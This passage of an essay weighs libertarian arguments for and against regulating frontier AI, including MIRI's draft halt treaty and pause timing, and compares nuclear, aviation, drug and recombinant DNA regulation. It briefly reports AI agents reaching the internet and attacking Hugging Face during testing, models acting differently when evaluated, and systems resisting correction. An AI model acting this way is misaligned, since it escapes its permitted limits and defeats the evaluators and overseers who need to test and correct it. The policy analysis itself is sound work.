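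Libertarian support for regulation is also weak evidence that libertarian principles favour it. People who dislike regulation will ask for it only if they are very worried, so the libertarians who ask for it will be unusually pessimistic about AI. A rights-based libertarian may share their fears and still object to regulation as coercion.

### When more alignment means fewer good outcomes

Drake Thomas gave a counterexample when he commented on a draft of this argument in 2023. In his example, AI arrives in ten years without government intervention, with a 90 per cent chance that it destroys humanity and a 10 per cent chance that a technology company aligns it and creates a utopia. Intervention delays AI's arrival to twenty years and raises the chance of alignment to 20 per cent, but if AI is aligned, there is a 75 per cent chance that the result is a dictatorship.

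The chance of a good outcome is the chance that someone aligns AI multiplied by the chance that things go well if they do:

- Without intervention: 10% × 100% = 10%.
- With intervention: 20% × 25% = 5%.

Intervention makes alignment twice as likely but a good outcome half as likely. With the other numbers fixed, the two policies are equally likely to produce a good outcome when the chance of dictatorship is 50%, because 20% × 50% is also 10%. If the chance of dictatorship is lower than that, intervention makes a good outcome more likely.

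In general, if *a* is the chance of alignment without intervention and *b* the chance with it, intervention helps when the chance of dictatorship is below 1 − *a*/*b*. The table varies the starting risk but keeps Thomas's assumption that intervention adds ten percentage points to the chance of alignment.

| Chance of alignment without intervention | Chance with intervention | Intervention helps if the chance of dictatorship is below |
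|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 91% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |

Two people can therefore agree on how likely a government is to abuse its power over AI and still reach opposite conclusions about regulation. Someone who expects alignment to fail can accept a high risk of tyranny that someone who expects it to succeed would reject, because the second person has much more to lose.

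Thomas's example also assumes that a company that aligned a superintelligence would always use it well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made, with little public oversight. If they had a 50 per cent chance of becoming dictators, the chance of a good outcome without intervention would fall to 5 per cent, the same as with intervention.

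That reply carries less weight for Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, than for people more hopeful about alignment research. The MIRI researchers think developers are not on track to align a superintelligence, and nobody can rule the world through an aligned one until it exists.

The example also treats dictatorship as no better than extinction. If extinction counted as zero and life under the dictatorship were a third as good as life in the utopia, Thomas's two policies would again be equal. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would need a lower chance of dictatorship than the table gives.

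### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares bases his case for regulation on property rights. If a factory's lead dust poisons a neighbour's child, most libertarians agree that the owner should pay for the damage. An owner who might cause more damage than he could pay for can take out liability insurance. For example, if each of a hundred people has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own, they can expect one such accident between them, and can cover it if each pays in a tenth of what they own.

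This arrangement fails for extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and so would gladly sell an AI company cheap cover against killing everyone. Soares therefore wants developers to pay everyone they endanger for the risk, directly and in advance, which he calls apocalypse insurance. In his view, a company that keeps the profits of a gamble while the public bears the losses is stealing from the public, even if the gamble succeeds.

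One reader of the proposal worked out a premium, which comes to the following:

- **Chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100:** 0.38 per cent, an estimate from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction.
- **Value of the world:** 20 years of global output at about $100 trillion a year, or $2,000 trillion.
- **Expected loss:** 0.38 per cent of $2,000 trillion, or $7.6 trillion. That is about $950 for each of 8 billion people.
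- **Annual premium for the whole industry:** $7.6 trillion in 77 equal payments, or about $99 billion.

This greatly understates the loss, because it counts only economic output and not the value of the lives lost. But the probability matters even more. At 10 per cent, which Scher and colleagues say is many experts' estimate, the expected loss would be $200 trillion, or $25,000 a person, and the annual premium would be about $2.6 trillion. The scheme could be a heavy tax or, in effect, a ban, depending on whose estimate of the probability it used.

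Nobody can base that estimate on past cases, as insurers do for house fires, because there are none. Soares suggests large prediction markets, in which people bet real money on the outcome. But traders who bet on extinction could not collect their winnings, so the price would probably understate the risk, for the same reason that ordinary insurance would be too cheap.

Soares would also let companies pay part of the premium with a share of the wealth their AI might create. The same reader objected that a company planning to keep 10 per cent of the universe for itself could promise to keep only 9 per cent, call the difference its premium and carry on as before. If companies couldn't pay this way, though, the premium might stop a project with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of making it perfect.

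It is doubtful whether this scheme is still a market. In a market people can refuse to sell, and some would not accept a serious risk of death for any sum. If everyone had to consent, one wealthy person could stop the industry by refusing. If consent were unnecessary, somebody would have to set the price and force companies to pay it, which makes the premium a tax like the one Acemoglu and Lensman propose. Libertarian critics add that officials could invent harms to justify charging for anything they disliked. Soares hopes people could enforce the scheme by refusing to trade with companies that did not pay, but he concedes no such system exists.

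He offers the scheme to show that libertarians can consistently object to uncompensated risk, rather than as a workable policy. He turns to a halt enforced by states because no other institutions are available to enforce one. But the principle covers only harm that violates somebody's rights, and a strict libertarian might see no violation if AI systems lawfully outcompeted people for work, land and energy until people had nothing left.

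### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky grew up reading libertarian science fiction and accepts that every law rests on a threat of violence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that force is much easier to live with in a well-run state, because it comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes can expect not to be shot, which is a great improvement on bandits even if the taxes are unjust.

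He then asks whom a product can hurt. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would usually leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities or countries can set different rules and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the world, he thinks only an international agreement is enough. He puts superintelligence in this last group, since nobody could escape it by moving away.

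For that reason, Yudkowsky considers a national ban inadequate. When campaigners asked him about a proposed American ban on new data centres, he told them a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre in another country. The campaigners later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

Partial measures fail for a related reason. Closing one coal-fired power station slightly reduces the carbon dioxide in the air, but closing 5 per cent of AI research does not save 5 per cent of the people; it only delays the same result slightly. If the head of a leading laboratory resigned or a company closed, competitors would buy the chips and hire the staff. Writing after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning to condemn such attacks. He argues that they are wrong and also could not stop AI.

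One of the essay's readers agreed that force should be predictable but denied that states necessarily make it so. Governments make exceptions to their rules, and prosecutors choose whom to pursue. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports this objection. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a short prohibition that leaves officials little to interpret.

His critics also say that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce such a ban. He replies that people once said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, yet states slowed it for decades without a worldwide tyranny. He adds that the ban would barely affect most people, since it would only stop them from spending billions on smuggled chips and a secret data centre.

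Enforcement against a state would be harder. Yudkowsky says that if North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips and diplomacy failed, other countries should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, despite North Korea's nuclear arsenal. He does not expect North Korea to retaliate, because it would lose the war that followed. He thinks stating the threat plainly in advance makes it less likely that anyone will have to act on it. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 1 per cent could reasonably think the risk of nuclear war was greater.

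### The draft agreement for an international halt

MIRI has drafted the kind of agreement that Yudkowsky wants. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead it and that other countries join. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before another country did.

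The limits count the arithmetic operations used in training. Developers could freely train models with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ the agreement would forbid training. This ceiling is well below the frontier. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, and the draft would also allow specialised AI such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

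Inspectors would verify the limits by monitoring hardware. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that much, so the rule would cover far more than the few frontier companies.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After ten years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes nearly a million today, and governments would have to monitor home computers. The research restrictions are meant to avoid that, but they involve checks on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research, including interviews and protection for informants.

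If a country broke the rules, the others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, limited cyber or military attacks. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could try to make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed that their methods worked, among other conditions. They think a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough, and they are prepared for one lasting decades. They believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist.

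*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that even if alignment were solved, governments would still have to restrict who could build advanced AI, because one aligned system does not stop somebody else from building an unaligned one. Rules that could keep advanced AI from almost everyone could also keep it from everyone. One reader replied that aligned systems with a head start in industry and technology could defend people against later, dangerous ones. Another feared that a regime capable of preventing unauthorised AI indefinitely would have to be more stable than any state in history, and that a bad government with such powers might never fall.

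### What delay buys

All these proposals assume that researchers would use the extra time well. One critic of the libertarian case replied in 2023 that early delay achieves very little. Stopping computer chip production for a year in 2003 would have postponed AI by about a year, but researchers would have learned almost nothing about alignment in that time because they had nothing like a modern system to study. The critic thought the same was probably true of 2013 and even 2018. On this view, progress depends on how many able people work on the problem and how closely their test systems resemble the dangerous ones.

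The critic thought that a ban on starting large training runs was the worst kind of delay. It would keep better models from safety researchers while other people went on improving training methods. Companies that expected the ban to end could also stockpile chips and begin enormous runs as soon as it ended. This unused computing power, known as a compute overhang, would then cause a jump in capabilities. The critic was more hopeful about delaying a model's release for safety evaluations, since researchers could study the finished model in the meantime.

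MIRI's draft would restrict research on training methods and monitor chip production, so less progress would build up during the halt. But it would worsen researchers' lack of access to more capable systems for as long as the halt lasted. Amodei's plan to pause late avoids this second problem but relies on developers to recognise the right moment.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can time a halt to just before a model becomes dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Waiting would also require more intrusive government. Before a dangerous model exists, inspectors can concentrate on large training runs. Once one exists, they also have to control who runs it, on any hardware capable of running it. A libertarian who thinks a halt will eventually be necessary therefore has a particular reason to want it early.

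*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses an economic model to examine a pause in development during which researchers learn nothing. Such a pause prolongs people's exposure to existing systems. If computing power grows during the pause, the developer also restarts with more of it and passes through the later stages faster, which shortens exposure to later systems. In the model, these two effects balance for a pause that starts in month 12.8. Earlier pauses lower the risk, and later ones raise it.

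This reverses the usual worry about an overhang, but only because of the model's assumption that the danger of reaching each new level rises in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles that danger, the rush after a pause could add risk. The result also means the case for Amodei's late pause depends heavily on what researchers learn during it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how well a pause by two developers would hold. At the start, the developer that is behind would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. After both have complied for 24 months, it would need only about six, so inspectors would have less time to notice. An agreement meant to last decades, like MIRI's, would need verification that improved faster than cheating became easier.

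Advocates of delay also disagree about its length. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose writers include Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group would slow research, make companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues for a much shorter delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without a great medical advance. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

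Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery, but he asks only what is best for existing people and says an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Future generations have no illness for the surgery to cure, and they would lose everything if it failed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A libertarian can also object that a company building superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, without the consent that a surgeon needs from a patient.

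### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a course between halting AI development and leaving it to the market. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and nobody knows what such systems would do. A government needs years to hire experts and set up secure ways of testing models and sharing information, so if it waits for certainty, it will act too late or in a panic.

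Winter and Bullock reply to Thierer that even people who think governments regulated nuclear power too heavily do not want private individuals to buy nuclear weapons. They argue that the state will get involved sooner or later if AI has comparable military uses, and that an ignorant state is likely to regulate badly. Ball makes a similar argument, but Winter and Bullock go further than he does and would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, as long as it does not hold back innovation.

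Most of their measures concern information:

- Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details privately to a government agency.
- Independent or government auditors would check whether those policies were adequate and whether companies followed them.
- The law would protect employees who reported a serious danger, even if their employer had broken no law.
- Governments would pay enough to attract experts, test models themselves, and help companies protect their models from theft.

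Reporting requirements could be very light. Winter and Bullock say a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Protecting employees might matter more. OpenAI once threatened to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company, and its staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

They also want rules that governments can update. SB 1047, the California bill that Ball opposed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold faster than a legislature, though with some loss of democratic control.

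Winter and Bullock reject a halt partly because research would continue in authoritarian countries, and partly because advanced AI might prevent disasters such as pandemics or nuclear war. The first reason has little force against a treaty that those countries joined and obeyed. But Winter and Bullock think a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future, and advise people who want one to support their measures in the meantime.

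Winter and Bullock take seriously the sceptic's suspicion that officials given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example, but add that one might want officials to have the same powers in a real emergency. They rely on oversight by elected bodies and on measures that are hard to abuse, such as making an agency good at testing models, which gives it little power to threaten anyone. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, though this would do little to stop a government that could change the law.

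The plan's greatest difficulty is deciding when to move from preparation to action. Winter and Bullock favour rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, but Anthropic found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds. A well-informed agency might do better, or it might find the results just as ambiguous even with more staff.

MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty begins in much the same way, with chip tracking, limited information sharing and research on verification. MIRI would then use that knowledge to negotiate limits on training before anyone could prove that the next model was dangerous. Winter and Bullock would wait for clearer evidence, accepting a greater risk that the evidence comes too late.

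## What the regulation of other technologies shows

Predictions about how governments would handle AI are based partly on how they handled earlier technologies. Opponents of regulation cite nuclear power and drug approval, where they say caution caused more deaths than it prevented. Supporters cite aviation, which became extremely safe under close supervision. People who favour voluntary measures cite the biologists who suspended some of their own experiments in 1974. Each case mixed voluntary and compulsory measures, so none shows clearly how well either works alone.

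| Technology | What was voluntary | What the state compelled |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Operators inspect and grade one another through an industry body | Licences to build and run reactors, inspections, fines |
| Aviation (US) | Staff and airlines report their own mistakes | Certification of aircraft, airlines and pilots |
| Drugs (US) | Little of importance | Evidence of safety before sale from 1938, and of effectiveness from 1962 |
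| Recombinant DNA (US) | A moratorium in 1974 and scientists' recommendations in 1975 | Safety rules from 1976 for research with federal funding |

### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

American nuclear plants that opened in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months each to build. Similar reactors in the late 1970s typically took 150 to 200 months, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Its author, Pielke, reports that the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The changes often applied to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

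Regulation was only one cause of the rising costs. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total capacity doubled. For three of the four main designs, the first plant was the cheapest, although the industry had expected repetition to lower costs. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase for one common design between 1976 and 1987. According to a government cost database from 1988, the causes were new safety rules and the redesign and rework that followed, but also poor planning and low morale.

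To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its construction cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30 per cent of the rise to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work, and another 30 per cent to research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell. Most of the rest came from workers becoming less productive for other reasons. Safety rules probably influenced those last two causes as well, so regulation's share could be higher. But the building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, and regulation's share of the rise may differ for other parts of the plant.

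French costs rose less, although France also regulated its reactors. How the United States regulated and built its reactors may therefore have mattered more than the fact that it regulated them. The history also counts against Winter and Bullock's proposal for an agency that can update its rules quickly, since rule changes during construction helped make American reactors expensive. AI developers could adapt to such changes more easily, though, because training a model takes months rather than a decade.

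Nuclear regulators were not always strict. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and its overseers in Congress shared an interest in preserving the status quo, until civic groups and ambitious politicians broke up the arrangement in the 1970s. Libertarians can cite this history in support of both their usual complaints about regulation, since industry first captured the regulators and regulation later became excessive.

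### Deaths from the coal burned instead

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody was injured, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed reactors, tightened its inspections. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied what happened when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, shut two nuclear plants in 1985. Its coal plants replaced all the lost electricity. In the counties where air pollution rose above a certain level, babies weighed about 134 grams less at birth.

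This is good evidence that a rule aimed at one danger can increase another, though Severnini measured birth weight rather than deaths. The shutdowns also had serious causes. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at one plant in four years, and an independent review indicated that operators could not safely shut down the other plant's reactors in an accident. Severnini did not estimate the harm from any accident the closures prevented.

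Two larger estimates of the harm from building fewer reactors cover decades. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that cleaner air would have saved 141 million years of life in the United States and 318 million worldwide if countries had kept building reactors as they did before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They warn against taking the worldwide figure literally, and they could not put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller industry avoided. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate that without Three Mile Island the United States would have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths by 2020. In their scenario, the country has 200 more reactors, reactors are about three times as powerful, and nuclear power supplies 94 per cent of its electricity.

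The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because Poberejsky and Gex say that Three Mile Island halted the growth of American nuclear power, while Makarin and colleagues treat that growth as having continued until Chernobyl. Neither paper isolates the effect of regulation. Makarin and colleagues emphasise politics, reporting that fossil-fuel companies gave more money to members of Congress after Chernobyl and that members who received it were more likely to vote against nuclear power.

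Opponents of AI regulation can draw a sound lesson from nuclear regulation. Officials have reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for a meltdown but rarely for the deaths that a cancelled reactor would have prevented. If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it could also lead to deaths that few people would blame on officials. Supporters of regulation can reply that accidents turned the public against nuclear power, and that preventing them would have helped the industry more than lighter rules.

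Nuclear power differs most from AI in how bad the worst outcome could be. Even Chernobyl did far less damage than the extinction that some experts fear from AI, so the number of lives lost to caution about reactors is not a basis for judging how much caution about AI would be excessive.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, American utilities feared that another accident at any one plant could close them all. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams of experienced engineers visit each plant, compare it with the best in the industry and give it a grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows the heads of the utilities how their plants compare. The utilities also came to share more of the cost of accidents as the government phased out its programme of indemnifying operators, according to *When Does Regulation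 by Insurance Work?* (2025).

Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows how much the institute relied on the NRC. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. The company acted only after the NRC closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the directors a severe assessment of the company's management, and the two most senior executives soon left.

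Even together, INPO and the NRC failed to catch severe corrosion in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, where leaking acid had eaten through the steel, according to the NRC. Only a thin layer of metal still held in the cooling water. Lochbaum (2017) says that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island, and that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor.

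In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to argue that industry bodies were key to making nuclear power and aviation safer. They think AI bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum could do something similar by drawing on the companies' expertise without imposing excessive burdens. But they chose two industries in which such bodies had succeeded, so their study can show how voluntary schemes work at their best but not how often they succeed. Both industries also had a licensing regulator throughout, and two of the paper's seven recommendations are for national regulators.

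AI companies have less reason to cooperate than the utilities did. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a utility that told others how it had solved a safety problem lost no customers. An AI company that explains how it trained a safer model may help a competitor. But AI companies might also come to fear that one company's disaster would bring restrictions on all of them.

### Aviation's reports and certificates

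An airline cannot legally carry passengers in the United States without certified aircraft, licensed pilots and its own operating certificate, all of which come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But inspectors see few of the small mistakes that precede accidents. In 1975 the government therefore started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, controllers and others use voluntarily. It works as follows:

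- Someone who makes or sees a mistake reports it to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them.
- NASA removes the names, analyses the report and warns the industry of hazards.
- If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it will generally waive the penalty for a person who reported promptly, provided that the violation was accidental and not criminal.

The Aerospace Corporation assessed the system for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was considering a version for nuclear plants. It found the system successful, fairly cheap and acceptable to people throughout aviation. The waiver of punishment has value only if people could otherwise be punished, so it depends on compulsion.

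The FAA later extended the idea to airlines that disclose their own violations. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the planes for several days. In AeroSafety World (2008), outside reviewers describe the 13 recommendations they made after the episode became public, including some on voluntary disclosure and the FAA's own culture. A study by the IBM Center for The Business of Government concludes that voluntary programmes should complement traditional enforcement rather than replace it.

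Compulsory certification can also fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019.

Flying has nevertheless become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculate that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, a fall in risk by a factor of about 39. Engines, navigation and flight simulators improved over the same period as reporting and certification, so it is impossible to tell from these rates how much each contributed. But the rates do show that heavy regulation is compatible with a large industry and a steep fall in risk.

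Reporting works well in aviation partly because thousands of similar aircraft make millions of flights, so one crew's report of a fault can protect many others. Pilots also have a strong personal interest in preventing crashes. AI models, by contrast, change every few months. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that AI models can cause harm in many settings and may show unexpected abilities after release, so nobody can list in advance every kind of incident worth reporting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness standards.

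A similar system might still have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI employee who saw agents reaching the internet in May could have reported it to a neutral body, which could have warned other developers and asked whether they had seen the same thing.

### Drug approval after thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. The scandal led Congress to strengthen the law in 1962, requiring companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

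The case therefore supports regulation, but less clearly the 1962 law that followed it. Kelsey held up thalidomide under the existing law, which already required evidence of safety. Hooper and Henderson, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute (2024), argue that the FDA had not rejected the drug and might eventually have approved it. They quote two drug researchers who thought that even the 1962 law would not have kept it off the market, because the usual animal tests might not have revealed the danger. On this view, Kelsey's delay protected Americans by giving doctors abroad time to discover the harm. Supporters of slowing AI could cite this benefit of delay, but it depends on other countries discovering the harm first and surviving it.

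Critics of the 1962 law often leave out that it also tightened control of experiments on people. Thalidomide's American manufacturer had given doctors more than two million tablets as an "investigational" drug, and some American babies were harmed. OpenAI's agents also did their damage during testing rather than after a sale.

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to weigh the law's costs against its benefits. He used earlier trends to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and found that it had markedly reduced innovation. He valued the missing drugs by what people had been willing to pay for earlier ones. He also used sales to estimate how much money the law saved people from wasting on useless drugs, reasoning that sales of such drugs should decline as doctors learn that they do not work. He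 found that the losses greatly exceeded the savings, with a net effect equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

The FDA approved an average of 50 innovative drugs a year in 1955–60 but only 17 a year in 1965–70, according to an article published by the Cato Institute. The fall is undisputed, but it is harder to tell how much of it the law caused. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. They found that the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Companies everywhere seem to have been running out of easy discoveries, but the decline was clearly worse in the United States.

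Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is also open to challenge, because it relies on doctors learning from experience which drugs work. Many patients recover without treatment, so experience can mislead doctors, which is why researchers run controlled trials. Drugs can evidently sell for years without working, since by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 products ineffective out of 3,443 that had reached the market before 1962.

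In *Peltzman Revisited*, a later reassessment, Mulligan (2022) uses more recent policy changes. He finds that after the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs, more companies entered the market and prices fell, and that these gains outweighed some loss of innovation. He also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is strong evidence that delaying approval can do great harm. But the companies had tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers, so the episode supports faster approval rather than removing the approval requirement.

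Drug approval also changed the industry's structure. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that regulation was a major cause of higher costs and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms. Critics of AI licensing fear a similar result.

Unusually, British drug companies at first accepted review voluntarily. From 1964 they submitted new drugs to the Committee on Safety of Drugs, which had no legal powers, and promised not to sell any that it had not cleared. The arrangement lasted until a licensing law took effect in 1971. The companies complied, but they sold most of their prescription drugs through a state-funded health service and knew that refusing would probably lead to legislation.

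Drug regulators have a great advantage over anyone who would approve AI, because they can test a drug on a few volunteers, then give it to some patients and a placebo to others and compare the results. A drug has the same effect on the body whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours considering approval for frontier AI, therefore lists measures that governments should pursue before they introduce approval. Peltzman's figure also cannot be applied to AI, because he weighed what buyers gained and lost, while the main argument for regulating AI concerns harm to people who never bought it.

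### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. No law required scientists to comply, but as far as anyone knows they did.

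About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they agreed, though not unanimously, to resume research under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued its guidelines in July 1976. These required more secure laboratories for more dangerous experiments, and some experiments also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on similar grades of biological safety.

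AI researchers have long been interested in the episode, and Grace wrote a case study of it for MIRI. The episode is the best of the four examples of voluntary restraint, because the scientists stopped before any accident had happened or any regulator had asked them to. But the pause lasted only months, relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and commercial pressure was just beginning. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and one of the inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976.

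The NIH rules applied to researchers with federal funding, who risked losing their grants if they broke them. Private companies were exempt, though many said they would comply. The threat of losing grants would have little force against frontier AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers. Congress debated binding laws for several years but passed none, and the NIH relaxed its rules as experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

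No study has measured what the moratorium achieved, and the low risk makes measuring it almost impossible. If the experiments would have been harmless anyway, the pause prevented no disaster. The scientists did show that people can stop, investigate and resume when the evidence is reassuring. They could investigate because weakened bacteria and secure laboratories let them study the organisms safely. Researchers can also study today's AI models safely, up to a point, but MIRI is worried about systems that nobody could contain.

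### Whether voluntary measures need a regulator

The cases moderately support the idea that voluntary schemes work best when a regulator backs them. INPO got the changes it wanted at Peach Bottom after the NRC had closed the plant. Aviation's promise of leniency is valuable because the FAA can punish violations. When an FAA supervisor treated disclosure as a substitute for enforcement, Southwest kept flying uninspected planes.

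Unlike these cases, a voluntary scheme without penalties in the chemical industry can be compared with a group of firms that did not join. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association required its members to adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, but it did not expel those that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical firms. Firms may have joined partly to improve their reputations without changing much.

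The moratorium on recombinant DNA and Britain's drug committee are partial exceptions, because both worked without legal penalties. But in each case the state funded much of the activity and could have intervened. By the same reasoning, the auditors in the White House Accord would have more influence if a regulator could act on their findings.

This pattern should appeal to some libertarians. INPO's engineers supplied detailed knowledge that the government lacked, and the NRC had the power to close a plant. That division of labour eases the knowledge problem and resembles the private institutions that Ball proposes for AI. The pattern offers much less support for a regulator that writes detailed rules and keeps changing them, as the NRC did while utilities were building reactors.

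The evidence is thin, though. People who already had a view about regulation picked most of these examples, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only a handful of self-governance efforts that resembled AI development. All four technologies in the table had some government oversight for most of their history, so nobody knows how INPO would have performed without the NRC, how safe airlines would have become with voluntary reporting alone, or how many reactors or drugs lighter regulation would have produced.

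Regulators of drugs and aircraft could test for most of the failures they cared about, but nuclear regulators could not stage a full meltdown. Instead they tested components, calculated how failures might combine, and learned from accidents. Three Mile Island was especially useful because it exposed weaknesses in equipment and training without killing anyone. The Hugging Face attack could serve the same purpose for AI if investigators establish its causes and other developers act on them. But AI systems are less well understood than reactors, and a misaligned system might resist attempts to study it. If the first serious alignment failure left people unable to correct the system, regulators would have no chance to learn from it.

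## Laws on frontier AI so far: what was predicted and what happened

American states regulated frontier AI before Congress did, though their first serious attempt, California's SB 1047, failed. During the fight over that bill, each side predicted what a frontier AI law would do. Three states have since passed milder laws, and the European Union's rules for the largest models became enforceable in August 2026. The predictions can now be compared with events, though the record is short and the milder state laws are a poor test of predictions about a stricter bill.

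### SB 1047 and its veto

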